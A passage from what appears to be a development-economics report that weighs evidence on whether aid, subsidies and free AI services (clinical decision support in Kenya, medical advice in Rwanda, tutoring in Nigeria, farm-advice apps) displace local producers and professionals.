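Arega and Shively also describe a case from Mozambique in which aid seems to have discouraged investment as well as lowered prices. In a 1996 study, David Tschirley and colleagues found that donors had supplied yellow maize below import parity, the price at which a trader could have imported it. Because shoppers could buy yellow maize instead of local white maize, farmers and traders had less reason to invest in growing and marketing the white maize. The size of the effect is uncertain because the data came from a period when Mozambique's prices were badly disturbed.

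### Trials with shoes and food boxes

Randomised trials avoid the problem that donors choose whom to help. TOMS, an American company, promises to give a child in need a pair of shoes for every pair it sells. In *Do In-Kind Transfers Damage Local Markets?*, Wydick, Katz and Janet (2014) studied 979 households in 18 communities in El Salvador. They randomly chose half the communities to get children's shoes at the start, and the rest got them after the study. Every household also received two discount coupons for a local shoe shop, so that the researchers could count how many people still bought shoes.

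In communities that had received shoes, 32.8% of households used the coupon for cheap shoes, compared with 33.6% elsewhere. For more expensive shoes, the figures were 32.7% and 35.0%. Families' reports of their purchases over three to four months suggested a somewhat larger effect, with about one fewer pair bought for every 20 donated. None of the main estimates was statistically significant, so chance alone could easily have produced them.

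Even a displacement rate of one in 20 may have mattered to the shops. In the communities without donated shoes, parents reported buying shoes for only 29% of children aged 6 to 12 during those months, so a fall of five percentage points would be about a sixth of those sales. The researchers calculated that the trial was too small to reliably detect a fall of less than about 14 percentage points, so it could have missed a true effect twice as large as their estimate. TOMS helped pay for the fieldwork, though the researchers had publicly registered their methods before they analysed any data.

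The shops sold mostly imported shoes, so the trial measured harm to Salvadoran shopkeepers but provided little evidence about harm to shoemakers. Wydick, Katz and colleagues found in a companion paper, *Shoeing the Children*, that children who received shoes were more likely to say that outsiders should provide for their family's needs. This change in attitude doesn't show that families had become less able to buy shoes.

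A larger trial in Mexico found clearer effects. In late 2003 the Mexican government began sending monthly boxes of rice, beans, oil, tinned fish and other packaged food to poor families in remote villages. For the trial, it randomly assigned villages to get food boxes, cash or nothing. *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran, 2019) analysed prices in 194 of these villages. A box of food makes a family better off as well as adding to the supply of food. The study therefore compared food with cash of about the same value to the family to isolate the effect of the extra supply.

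About 89% of households in the villages qualified, and the boxes were worth 16% of what a village had been spending on food. The prices of the donated foods fell by 3.7%, while cash barely changed prices. The fall lasted through the end of the data, between 8 and 22 months after deliveries began. Nearly all of the fall came from the poorer and more remote villages, where shops had few competitors and weak links to outside markets. The donated foods were 5% cheaper in those villages than in similar villages that got cash.

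The boxes cut into shop sales much more than the shoes did. A box was worth about 206 pesos, and families would have eaten 116 pesos' worth of its contents anyway, most of which they would have bought. Families buy rice every week and can stop as soon as a free supply arrives. A child who gets canvas loafers may still need school shoes, and a parent who puts off buying a pair may wait longer than the few months that Wydick and colleagues studied.

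As in El Salvador, the losses fell on shopkeepers, because nobody in the villages made the packaged food. The villages as a whole may have gained from some of this loss, because free food makes it harder for a shop with no rivals to charge more than it would in a competitive market. In the less developed villages, lower prices gave consumers an extra benefit worth about 14% of the value of the aid.

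### Which gifts are likely to do harm

The studies' findings conflict less than they seem to, because they cover gifts of different sizes, given to different people in different kinds of market. Harm is most likely when the gift is large compared with local supply. Used clothes outnumbered those made in Tanzania's factories by 27 to one, and the wheat sent to Ethiopia in 1999 equalled about 60% of the local crop. Free AI could become that large relative to local supply faster than grain or clothing can, because it needs no ships or warehouses. Where one extension worker serves 5,000 farmers, a popular app could soon answer more questions than the worker does. Whether those answers replace the worker's visits depends on how well they substitute for them, which has to be measured for each service.

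Targeting matters because it determines whether recipients would otherwise have been customers of local sellers. Ethiopia's safety net targeted people who couldn't buy enough grain. An AI tool placed only in clinics without a doctor would resemble that programme. A free chatbot that anyone in Kigali can use is more like the used-clothing trade, because it also reaches people who could have paid a local tutor or translator.

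The timing of food aid also matters, though the parallel with AI is less obvious. Donated food does the least damage when it arrives in the hungry months before a harvest and the most when it competes with the new crop. An AI service runs all year, but it may launch just as a local firm is looking for its first customers or a ministry is deciding how many nurses to train. FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, also separates the effects of aid after it arrives from an earlier "insurance effect", in which people who expect help may change their plans. A study that measures effects only from the day of delivery would miss these changes.

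Prices fall more in isolated markets because local sellers have nowhere else to sell. By analogy, free AI would most hurt people who can sell only locally, such as someone who teaches in a language that few foreigners speak. Donors most want to help the poorest places, but J-PAL's *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers in Mexico* implies that price effects will often be largest there, because those places tend to be the most remote.

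The evidence is thinnest on long-term effects, the part of Schultz's argument that matters most for local capacity. The two trials lasted months, and most of the food aid studies measured prices or production soon after deliveries. Frazer's study covered two decades and found large losses, but his method has trouble separating the effect of used clothing from other changes over that time. Abdulai and colleagues also mention the possibility that food aid lets governments go on neglecting roads, agricultural research and extension services. They leave the question open, and researchers can't answer it with grain prices or household surveys.

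## Evidence from aid that provides services, staff and subsidised supplies

Donated food and clothing affect local producers mainly by lowering the prices they can charge. Aid can also reduce local provision without changing prices, for example when aid agencies hire a ministry's nurses or when aid allows a government to spend its own health budget on something else. A subsidy can take customers from private dealers or lead buyers to expect the product free. Researchers have measured all of these effects, some with randomised trials, but none of the studies below involved AI, so they too bear on it only by analogy.

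### Hiring from the public service

Foreign organisations often pay far more than governments do. In one salary survey from the Democratic Republic of Congo, a financial assistant earned $87 a month from the government, $583 from an American NGO and $709 from a European one. When an NGO hires a nurse from a public clinic, the ministry loses a member of staff and the number of nurses in the country stays the same.

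In *The Impact of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Capacity*, Deserranno, Nansamba and Qian (2025) concluded that when a large foreign NGO began offering basic health care in rural Uganda, it reduced the number of government health workers and the amount of care they gave. The NGO often hired the government's worker where skilled people were scarce, but where they were more plentiful, it hired somebody else and added to the government's service. The figures that follow come from an earlier working paper on the same programme, *The Unintended Consequences of NGO-Provided Aid on Government Services in Uganda* (2020).

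Around 2009 the Ugandan government recruited unpaid volunteers to visit families with young children or pregnant women, give advice and hand out basic medicines. It wanted two volunteers in every village, but in the study area it found one in about half the villages and two in none. In June 2010 the NGO started a similar service in 66 of 127 villages, chosen by lottery. Its workers were also local and part-time, but they earned about $19 a month by selling soap, condoms, fortified oil and other household products during their visits.

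Two and a half years later, the NGO had roughly one worker in each village it had entered. In the villages that had started with a government volunteer, it had hired that volunteer about half the time. The displacement rate, counted in workers, was therefore about 0.5, and these villages still gained one health worker for every two the NGO recruited.

The results look much worse when measured by the care families said they received. In the same villages, the share of households that had received care from a government worker in the past year fell by 25 percentage points, while the share that had received care from an NGO worker rose by 26, a displacement rate of about 0.95. The share that had received care from anyone fell from about 59% to 45%. This could happen because two workers in the same village often visited the same families, while villages whose only worker had changed employer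 got fewer visits than before. If the NGO had counted only the households its own workers reached, it would have recorded a gain of about a quarter of households, even though fewer households were getting any care.

The working paper also reports that infant deaths were higher by about 64 per 1,000 births where the NGO hired the government's volunteer, and lower by about 39 where it hired someone else, than in similar villages the NGO had not entered. This comparison is much weaker than the one above, because the lottery decided which villages the NGO entered but not whom it hired there. The villages where it hired the volunteer were smaller and may have differed in other ways that affect infants' health. Only 36 of the villages it entered already had a volunteer, so each group has fewer than 20 villages. Deserranno and colleagues adjusted for village size, wealth and access to clinics, but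 they still call the comparison descriptive. The summary of the published article does not mention infant deaths.

If the deaths did rise, hiring alone can't explain it, because the volunteers the NGO hired still lived in the same villages. The likelier explanation is that the NGO paid its workers to sell products, not to give care. The NGO's workers across Uganda reported in a survey that they spent 21% to 37% of their time on free health services, which would be about three to five hours a week for the workers in this study. Government volunteers in similar areas spent about ten hours a week. An NGO that paid for home visits might have hired just as many volunteers and done much less harm.

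The villages without a government volunteer provide good evidence for the donors' side. The NGO had no health worker to displace there, and the share of households receiving care rose by 31 percentage points. Infant deaths fell by about 84 per 1,000 births, from 117. The lottery makes this comparison fair, though the fall in deaths is surprisingly large for a part-time worker's visits.

But in those villages, the share of households reporting that the local school had opened at least once in the past week fell by 5 percentage points, from 89%, and fewer children attended. The researchers suspect that the NGO had hired teachers, who were among the few other educated people there. They had no data on teachers to confirm this, and the evidence for the fall in attendance was statistically weaker than the evidence for the closures. If they are right, the health programme drew teachers away from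 schools, an effect that health surveys would not have detected.

An aid project can also take up a government worker's time without hiring the worker. Nagawa (2026), in *Foreign Aid and the Performance of Bureaucrats*, surveyed 559 mid-level officials in six Ugandan ministries about hypothetical projects that differed in pay, source of funding and how much freedom they offered. The officials said they would spend more hours on a project that paid more, and fewer on their regular duties. They preferred projects funded by their own government, but better pay could draw them to donors' projects. The survey did not measure the hours they actually worked. Still, the finding suggests that a count of staff could miss some crowding out. By analogy, a ministry that hosts a donor's AI pilot might keep all its programmers while the best of them neglect the payroll system.

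### Governments that move their own money

Suppose a government plans to spend $10 million on clinics and $10 million on roads. A donor then gives it $4 million for clinics, and the government moves $3 million of its own money from clinics to roads. Clinics end up with $11 million and roads with $13 million. An auditor would find that all the aid went to clinics, but three-quarters of it in effect paid for roads. Economists call aid fungible when the recipient can shift its own money in this way. The displacement rate for health spending here is 0.75.

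The best-known estimate for health comes from *Public financing of health in developing countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), which covered 111 countries between 1995 and 2006. For each extra dollar of health aid that a government received, it spent between $0.43 and $1.14 less of its own money on health. The lower figure is the more immediate response, and the higher one allows for the effect of one year's spending on the next. Governments' own health spending in developing countries nearly doubled over the period, so the estimate implies slower growth in these budgets, not cuts. Governments tended to spend more of their own money on health when more health aid went to NGOs, but the researchers couldn't say why.

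The data behind these figures are poor. Even for total government spending on health, 35% of the World Health Organization's figures were missing, and 44% of those for low-income countries. The researchers estimated the missing figures statistically. They calculated each government's own spending by subtracting the aid it received from its total spending, which can produce false evidence of displacement. If donors recorded $10 million of aid but only $6 million reached the ministry's accounts, subtracting the full $10 million makes the government appear to have spent $4 million less of its own money than it did.

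The researchers used a statistical method meant to deal with such errors, and with the possibility that aid goes to governments that already spend little on health. The economist David Roodman obtained their data and, in the Center for Global Development's *The Aid Fungibility Debate and Medical Journal Peer Review* (2012), disputed that the method had worked. The method uses earlier values of the data as instrumental variables and tests whether they are valid, but with too many instruments, the test tends to pass even when they are not. When Roodman reduced the number of instruments, the test began to fail. He accepted that governments receiving more health aid might well spend less of their own money on health, but he didn't think the study had shown that aid was the cause.

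Two Stanford researchers, Batniji and Bendavid (2012), retracted an essay that had also challenged the study. They had argued that a few unusual data points produced the result, but they had mistakenly left out an adjustment for permanent differences between countries. With the adjustment, they acknowledged, their results were much like the original ones. This supports the correlation but does not answer Roodman's point about its cause. Two of the original researchers helped write a reply, *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, in which Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013) maintained that displacement happens on average, but said that nobody knew whether governments put the money back when aid falls.

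More recent data point to a smaller effect. Federspiel and Borghi (2026), in *Aid, debt, International Monetary Fund conditionalities and domestic health financing*, studied 105 countries from 2005 to 2019. They used a similar method but took steps to limit the number of instruments. When health aid through the government rose by 1%, the government's own health spending fell by 0.026% the next year, with both measured as shares of national income. At the average levels in their data, that is a fall of roughly 16 cents for each extra dollar of aid, or about 50 cents if the higher aid continued for many years. These amounts are a third to a half of the comparable figures in the older study. The result is fragile, because it disappeared when Federspiel and Borghi measured aid and spending per person.

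They found no displacement from health aid that bypassed the government. One possible reason is that finance ministries can adjust their budgets only for aid they can see and predict. Most free AI services are gifts of software and staff time, which never enter the treasury, and a ministry can't redirect usage credits to other spending, such as roads. But it can cancel training or software it had planned to buy, and a government that has signed a three-year memorandum with an AI company can predict what it will receive.

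Fungibility isn't necessarily bad for the country. Batniji and Bendavid (2013), in *Considerations in Assessing the Evidence and Implications of Aid Displacement*, point out that a government with more money would sensibly spread it over several public services. Moving health money to a water treatment plant may save more lives than keeping it in health, but spending it on cars for the cabinet will not. Lu and colleagues could not trace where the money went, because few governments report their spending in enough detail. Their estimates are therefore weak evidence on whether countries lost anything overall, but they suggest that health ministries had less money of their own to train staff and maintain clinics.

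A randomised trial in Ghana shows how a shift of this kind can leave people worse off. Baldwin, Karlan and colleagues (2023), in *How Political Insiders Lose Out When International Aid Underperforms*, followed 97 pairs of villages for five years. About half of the pairs joined a development programme run by The Hunger Project, an international NGO, which set up new local councils to choose and manage projects. The governing party and its supporters expected a lot from the programme and shifted resources in response. The new institutions then performed worse than the old ones, and government supporters ended up poorer in the programme's villages than elsewhere.

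People's responses in Ghana depended on what they expected the programme to achieve, since they had to commit their resources before they could see its results. This is a worrying precedent for AI, because expectations of it are high. If a health ministry postpones a nursing college because it believes an AI service will make nurses far more productive, the country loses the nurses the college would have trained, whether or not the belief turns out to be true. The Ghanaian result is also reassuring in one respect, which is that displacement did harm only when the programme disappointed. If the new councils had worked as well as the institutions they drew resources from, villagers would have lost little.

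### Fertiliser subsidies and private dealers

Several African governments sell fertiliser to small farmers far below its market price. A farmer who would have bought a bag from a private dealer may buy a subsidised one instead, so the dealer loses a sale. Because both bags contain the same product, economists can measure displacement in kilograms without having to compare unlike services.

Ricker-Gilbert, Jayne and Chirwa (2011), in *Subsidies and Crowding Out*, followed farm households in Malawi over several years. They estimated that each extra kilogram of subsidised fertiliser reduced commercial purchases by 0.22 kilograms, so 100 kilograms of subsidised fertiliser added 78 kilograms to the total farmers acquired. The displacement rate was 0.18 among the poorest farmers and 0.30 among better-off ones, who were more likely to have already been buying from dealers. Because the government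 did not choose recipients by lottery, the estimates depend on how well the researchers adjusted for its choices.

In *Fertiliser Subsidies and Smallholder Commercial Fertiliser Purchases*, Mason and Jayne (2013) found a lower crowding-out rate of 0.13 in Zambia, but they warned that this figure leaves out theft. People diverted some of the subsidised fertiliser before it reached the intended farmers and sold it at market prices. Farmers who bought it would report ordinary commercial purchases, so legitimate dealers lost more sales than the survey answers implied.

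Most of the fertiliser sold in these countries is imported, so the local capacity at risk is a network of importers, lorry owners and village shops. Even a displacement rate of 0.2 could seriously harm that network. If a government hands out twice as much fertiliser as dealers would have sold, dealers would lose 40% of their sales at that rate. Free AI services could also cause large losses at a low displacement rate.

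### What people will pay after getting something free

Many business owners and some aid workers believe that people who receive something free will refuse to pay for it later. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people treat the first price they see as the proper one and resent paying more. But people can also learn from a free sample that a product is worth having, which is why companies give samples away. Experiments are needed to show which effect is stronger.

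Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, tested how subsidising a new, longer-lasting mosquito net in Kenya affected later demand for it. Families received vouchers to buy a net at a randomly chosen price between $0 and $3.80. A year later, all of them could buy another for $2.30. Families who had been offered the first net free or very cheaply were more willing to pay for the second. Their neighbours also learned from them and were more likely to buy a net. Dupas estimated a large effect from learning and none from anchoring, in which people treat an earlier subsidised price as normal and become less willing to pay more.

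By contrast, *To Charge or Not to Charge* (Fischer, Karlan and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in northern Uganda in which people bought less medicine in villages where it had first been free. Sellers went door to door with a common painkiller, a deworming drug and a zinc treatment for children's diarrhoea. On the first visit, they gave the medicines away in some villages and charged for them in others. They later returned and charged everyone.

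The two results are compatible if learning depends on the product. Kenyan families could discover that the new net was more comfortable and lasted longer than the nets they knew. Ugandan families had little to learn about a painkiller they had been taking for years, so a free packet could only lower their idea of what it should cost. Fischer and colleagues had chosen their three medicines to test this explanation. Demand fell in the order they predicted, with the largest drop for the most familiar product, but the differences between the products were small enough to be due to chance.

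AI advisers are new to most people in low-income countries, who find out what they can do by using them. By analogy with the nets, a free trial should make people more willing to pay for AI later. That would help a local company selling a similar AI service if it could match the free one's quality, but it would not help a human tutor. Tutoring and translation are more like the painkiller because people already know the services and their prices, and a year of free chatbot lessons could plausibly make a tutor's fee look excessive. Neither trial tested these effects on competitors, because both measured later demand for the same product that people had received free. Nobody knows how much a free product changes what people will pay for a rival one.

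### When outside provision adds to local provision

Outside aid sometimes causes local provision to grow, in fairly consistent circumstances. In *Do Input Subsidy Programs "Crowd In" or "Crowd Out" Commercial Market Development?*, an earlier study of fertiliser in Zambia, Xu, Burke and colleagues (2009) found that subsidies reduced commercial purchases where private dealers were already active, but seemed to increase them in poorer areas with few dealers. Farmers who have tried fertiliser for the first time may want more than the government provides, and this demand can support a dealer where there were previously no customers.

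Government budgets may follow a similar pattern. Batniji and Bendavid cite a study of Rwanda, Honduras and Thailand, whose governments appear to have increased their own spending on HIV as donors increased theirs. They suggest that aid is less likely to displace public money when it extends an existing programme than when it pays for something the government was already funding. This hypothesis rests on a few cases, but it fits the Ugandan villages. The NGO did the most good where the government had failed to find a volunteer, and its effect on health care was worst where it took over the volunteer the government had found.

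Donors of AI will find it hard to know in advance which situation they are entering. An AI tool needs fewer local staff than a network of health workers, which makes poaching less likely than in Uganda. But the people it needs, such as doctors who can check its answers and programmers who can connect it to hospital records, are among the hardest for a ministry to replace. Even a small project could do damage if it pays them several times their government salary.

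The Ugandan NGO could not reliably avoid the government's volunteers. Health centres were supposed to keep track of them, but most had too few staff, and no national office had a list. Health policy officials therefore did not know where the volunteers were and could not move government resources when the NGO arrived. Deserranno and colleagues recommend that governments and NGOs keep shared records of who works where, and that NGOs set their pay with local wages in mind. Both measures would cost little compared with the programmes themselves, and donors could adopt them for AI projects before anyone has measured a displacement rate.

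## Whether free AI replaces or extends local professionals

Free AI could affect local professionals in the same ways as earlier aid. It could push down their fees, compete for staff, lead governments to spend less on them, or change what customers will pay later. Since 2024, researchers have run field trials of AI in clinics, schools and villages in low- and middle-income countries, so part of the argument can now rest on data about AI itself. But none of the trials described here measured displacement. They recorded results for patients, pupils and farmers, and very little about the people and organisations that might otherwise have served them.

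### Where AI differs from earlier aid

Free AI doesn't have to be shipped, and one more user costs almost nothing. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, calculated that the model they tested in Kenyan clinics cost four cents a patient. A donor can therefore offer the same service to a whole country in the same week. A tutor who loses pupils to a charity's free lessons in one town can look for pupils in the next, but a tutor who loses them to free AI will find that pupils in the next town can use it too.

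Free AI reaches people unevenly because users need a phone, a data connection and some confidence with both. Krishna (2026), in *From agents to algorithms*, surveyed 2,068 smallholders in Bihar and Odisha, India, where 86% of men but 39% of women had a mobile phone. In Kenya, 51% of the FarmerChat users interviewed for 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) had attended a university or polytechnic. Free AI therefore tends to reach better-off people first, and they are the most likely to have already been paying a professional. Malawi's fertiliser subsidies displaced more private sales among better-off farmers than among the poorest, and free AI might similarly displace more paid services among better-off users.

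Unlike second-hand shirts, AI also improves from year to year. A translator whose work is too difficult for this year's model may lose clients to next year's. A displacement rate measured for one model could be out of date before researchers publish it. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their results describe one version of one model, and that newer versions will probably reason better.

Competition for staff should be a smaller problem with AI than it was in Uganda, though building an AI service still takes scarce local skills. For a Rwandan study described below, the local technology company Digital Umuganda supplied a recording app and speech-recognition software for Kinyarwanda, the national language. This gave a local firm extra business, but hiring similar engineers away from a ministry would have weakened the ministry.

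Governments can respond to AI as they do to other aid, by moving money elsewhere or dropping plans. They may be more tempted to do this with AI, because software advice costs much less than human advice. None of the trials tested what people would pay a human adviser after using a free AI one. Krishna also drew on 82 interviews in India, Sri Lanka, Kenya and Malawi, and concluded that farmers valued AI most when an extension agent or a village businesswoman helped them use it. Demand for human advisers may therefore survive, though people don't always pay for services they praise in interviews.

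### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a Nairobi social enterprise, runs private clinics where patients see clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o during the visit and warns of possible mistakes, but the officer decides whether to act on the warnings. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of about 40,000 visits, reported that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

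Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial from April to July 2025. They gave AI Consult to 52 of 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and for 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but chance could explain that difference. But expert reviewers gave higher ratings to the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans of officers who had AI Consult.

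Visit length is the most useful result for judging displacement. The median was 11 minutes in both groups, and visits with the tool were if anything slightly longer. Officers with AI Consult didn't see patients any faster, so Penda couldn't have treated the same number of people with fewer officers. During those three months, at least, the tool supplemented the officers' work without replacing any of it.

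The tool may also have raised demand for specialists. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping her and says that on any other day the child would have gone home. The trial offers only faint support for a wider effect. Officers with the tool referred 34% of eligible young children to a nutritionist, compared with 29% for officers without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

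But a tool that complements clinical officers can still substitute for doctors. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on AI and employment, explains that a technology can lower experts' wages when it lets more people do expert work. If an officer with AI Consult can handle cases that used to need a doctor, clinics may hire more officers and fewer doctors. The trial could not have detected this, because officers with and without the tool shared the same clinics and managers. It also did not report staffing or hiring outcomes.

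### Medical advice in Rwanda

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a Gates-funded study, compared language models with Rwandan doctors and nurses. Both the models and the clinicians answered questions about typical patients, recorded by 101 community health workers in four districts. Experts scored a sample of the answers out of five on each of 11 criteria. The models outscored the clinicians, and Google's Gemini 2 beat the general practitioners by 0.83 points on average. The models did slightly worse in Kinyarwanda but still outscored the clinicians. Some of the gap may reflect style, because the clinicians wrote short answers and the experts seemed to prefer long, structured ones.

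A general practitioner's answer cost $5.43 on average, a nurse's $3.80 and a model's less than half a cent. Rutunda and colleagues paid the clinicians consultants' rates, so they think the human figures are probably too high. No clinicians lost work in the study, because they were simulating a remote advice service that didn't exist.

Whether AI could crowd out clinicians here depends on whether Rwanda would otherwise have staffed such a service with people. Suppose each of the country's 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, or about 15 million a year. At the study's prices, answers from nurses would cost about $57 million a year and answers from a model about $66,000. Rwanda's government is short of health money and would be unlikely to pay for the nurses, so AI wouldn't realistically be replacing a human service on that scale. But the ministry might have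 opened a smaller telephone line for emergencies or difficult pregnancies, and it has less reason to do so if a free AI adviser is available.

Somebody also has to check the AI's answers, which could create work for local clinicians. The study's expert evaluators earned $9.17 per assessment. Rutunda and colleagues calculated that even at a tenth of that price, checking one answer a day for every community health worker would cost more than $13 million a year. They concluded that human checking on this scale is impractical and recommended research into automating it. If that research succeeds, local clinicians will lose most of this potential new work.

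### After-school tutoring in Nigeria

A World Bank trial in Nigeria used free AI in a way that created paid work for local teachers (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025, *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*). The trial involved pupils aged about 15 at nine public schools in Benin City. A lottery decided which volunteers could attend twelve 90-minute after-school sessions of English practice in June and July 2024. The pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4. Teachers gave them an opening prompt, walked around the room and kept them on task, but did not teach directly.

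Pupils who won places scored 0.24 standard deviations higher in English than those who didn't, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 59% of the comparison group. The researchers equate this gain with a year and a half of ordinary Nigerian schooling. Only 64% of the pupils with places and 50% of the others took the final test, which could have distorted the result, but the researchers still found a gain when they checked for this problem.

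The programme engaged 55 tutors and monitors, including reserves, for 657 pupils. Tutor training, stipends and transport cost about $7,400 of a $31,700 budget, while Copilot was free. The AI therefore complemented teachers' work during those six weeks. It is unknown whether the programme was a better use of the money than human tutoring, because no group was tutored by teachers without AI. De Simone and colleagues recommend adding such a group in future. They doubt that extra time with teachers explains the gain, since earlier research found that human tutoring achieves little in large groups.

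The researchers did not report whether families spent less on private tutors. They also left open whether a longer programme would change how teachers taught ordinary lessons. A teacher who knows that pupils will practise with a chatbot in the afternoon might put less effort into the morning class, or use it to teach something harder. Six weeks was probably too short for such habits to form, and certainly too short for an education ministry to change how many teachers it trained.

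### Advice for farmers

The survey of FarmerChat users contains signs that the app both replaces and extends the work of local professionals. 60 Decibels, a research company, interviewed 450 Kenyan farmers in July and August 2025, chosen at random from a list that Digital Green supplied. For 83%, the app was the first service of its kind they had been able to use, and 87% said they couldn't easily find a good alternative. That suggests most users had few other services for the app to replace. But a third of the farmers named extension workers among their trusted sources of farming information, so some presumably had one to ask.

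One farmer told 60 Decibels that the app was "cheaper and more accessible than going to an extension officer". Another said he had stopped going around asking people for advice. A third checked the app's recommendations with an agrovet, a shop that sells farm supplies and animal medicines, before following them. Among farmers who had acted on their latest answer, about 14% mentioned using veterinary services. The app may therefore have led farmers to take fewer questions to extension agents and more business to shops and vets. A few quotations can't show how often either happened, and 60 Decibels did not ask farmers whether they now saw agents more or less often.

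A trial under way in Kenya could help show whether free AI replaces local professionals or extends their work. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate 2025) sets out a registered plan to study 3,000 farm households in 600 villages in Nakuru County, with completion planned for March 2027. In half the villages, chosen at random, the researchers help farmers install the FarmerChat app. One of the main outcomes is access to and use of agricultural extension. Since that could include both use of the app and contact with people, the researchers will need to separate the two. If farmers with the app turn to extension agents less often than farmers without it, that will be direct evidence that the app is a substitute. The comparison will miss any change in hiring that affects the whole county.

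The case for AI in farm advice often rests on savings that would be hard to make without employing fewer people. The Rockefeller Foundation, a funder of FarmerChat, says traditional extension in India costs $35 a farmer and expects AI to cut that to as little as $0.35. It presents this as a nearly hundredfold cut in the Indian government's costs. OpenAI cites the same two figures as an early estimate. Krishna gives similar figures of $30 a farmer for conventional extension, $3 for earlier digital services and $0.30 for AI.

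A government that kept all its agents and added the app would pay $35.35 per farmer, not $0.35. It could save money only by spending less on conventional extension, and *Grounding AI in practice*, by Davis, Jones-Garcia and Singaraju, notes that staff are the largest expense in extension budgets. A finance ministry that took the funder's estimate at face value would therefore expect to employ far fewer agents, though the estimate is not evidence that India has cut any posts or plans to.

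Davis and colleagues argue that AI cannot fully replace extension workers. They held discussions with about 30 extension officers from seven countries, who described building trust over tea and small talk, working out what a farmer really meant, and judging when to speak formally. Extension workers also give hands-on help and put farmers in touch with others in the food business. The officers had an obvious interest in stressing what a chatbot can't do, but the list is plausible. Still, it doesn't protect their jobs, because a government may decide to stop paying for the whole service once an app handles routine questions.

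### How many jobs AI could affect

Estimates of job exposure seem to suggest that AI threatens few jobs in low-income countries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed to AI, compared with 0.4% in low-income countries. Exposure tends to be greater in better-paid occupations, which are less common in poor countries.

The 0.4% is a measure of exposure, which estimates whether AI could technically do a job's tasks, not whether it will replace the job. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that exposure measures leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine whether AI is adopted, and that high exposure may help workers or harm them. Price is one of those economic factors, so subsidizing AI could lead to more of the exposed jobs being replaced. The measures also count only existing jobs, so they can't include nursing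 or teaching posts that a government decides not to create. The review dates from September 2025, and AI models have become far more capable since then.

A small share of all jobs can also be large compared with a single profession. A country with 25 million people and 10 million workers would have about 7,500 doctors at the average rate for sub-Saharan Africa. About 40,000 of its jobs, or 0.4%, would be highly exposed. These might not include any doctors' jobs, but a country could lose an entire profession with little change in total employment.

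There is better evidence that AI has replaced some translators, although it isn't specific to low-income countries. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for substitutable skills such as writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% on online labour markets, where clients around the world hire freelancers. A translator in Nairobi could lose foreign clients this way even if nobody had offered free AI in Kenya, so such losses shouldn't count against a beneficial deployment there. The figures cover online freelancers, not translators who work for local courts, law firms or hospitals, and the trials described above did not include lawyers or translators.

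New entrants may be the first to lose work. According to the same review, American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13%, while in Denmark the economic effects were below 1%. A cut like the American one in a low-income country could leave its professions with too few recruits to replace the people who leave, even while experienced members were still fully employed. Neither figure comes from a country with a severe shortage of professionals, so the effect in such a country could be quite different.

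### Whether there is anybody to displace

Donors' best reply to concerns about displacement is that most people who use free AI had no professional to consult. The evidence for this is good in farming. Krishna reports that government extension workers reached fewer than 10% of Indian farm households in 2018–19, and that 13% of Malawian farmers received advice from a lead farmer (a local farmer who passes on advice to neighbours) over two years. If the users of an Indian farming app are typical of farmers there, more than nine in ten would have seen no government extension worker that year, so the app couldn't have replaced a visit for them.

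The reply is weaker than those figures suggest, because the users aren't typical farmers. Krishna notes that richer, better-connected farmers get most of the benefit from lead-farmer schemes, and the Kenyan survey suggests that educated farmers are the ones who use apps. The farmers who have an agent now, and could lose that access, may therefore be among the first to get the AI.

Professionals can also be unemployed during a shortage, because a government may not be able to pay as many as people need. Suppose a district needs 100 nurses, has 50 trained ones and can afford to employ 40. It has 60 fewer working nurses than it needs, yet ten trained nurses are out of work. If a free AI service leads the ministry to cut the budget to 35 posts, the service has crowded out five nurses despite the shortage. Training more nurses would not help until there was money to employ them.

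People with jobs can be underused too. Davis and colleagues recommend one extension worker for every 500 farmers, but say many countries have closer to one for every 5,000. Even so, salaries take up most of the budget and leave little for field visits, so the few workers there are can be underemployed because they have no money for fuel. A free app might make them more useful by passing on the cases that need a visit. But a donor who wants farmers to get more advice should also compare the app with paying for fuel.

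Because agents are so few, losing even a handful can matter. At one agent for every 5,000 farmers, a district of 100,000 farmers has 20 agents. If a popular app leads the district to leave five posts empty when people retire, the district loses a quarter of its public advisers. The app's designers could still truthfully report that nearly all its users had never met an agent.

The effect of free AI on local professionals depends partly on whether a country lacks trained people or the money to pay them. If a ministry has money for nursing posts but can't find nurses to fill them, a free AI service is unlikely to take anyone's job now, though it could reduce the number of nurses later if the ministry responds by training fewer. If the ministry is short of money, an AI service that seems to do part of a nurse's work gives it an immediate reason to fund something else. The scarcity of professionals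 is therefore good evidence that AI is doing little harm to the few working now, but weak evidence about how many there will be in ten years.

### When an assistant starts to work alone

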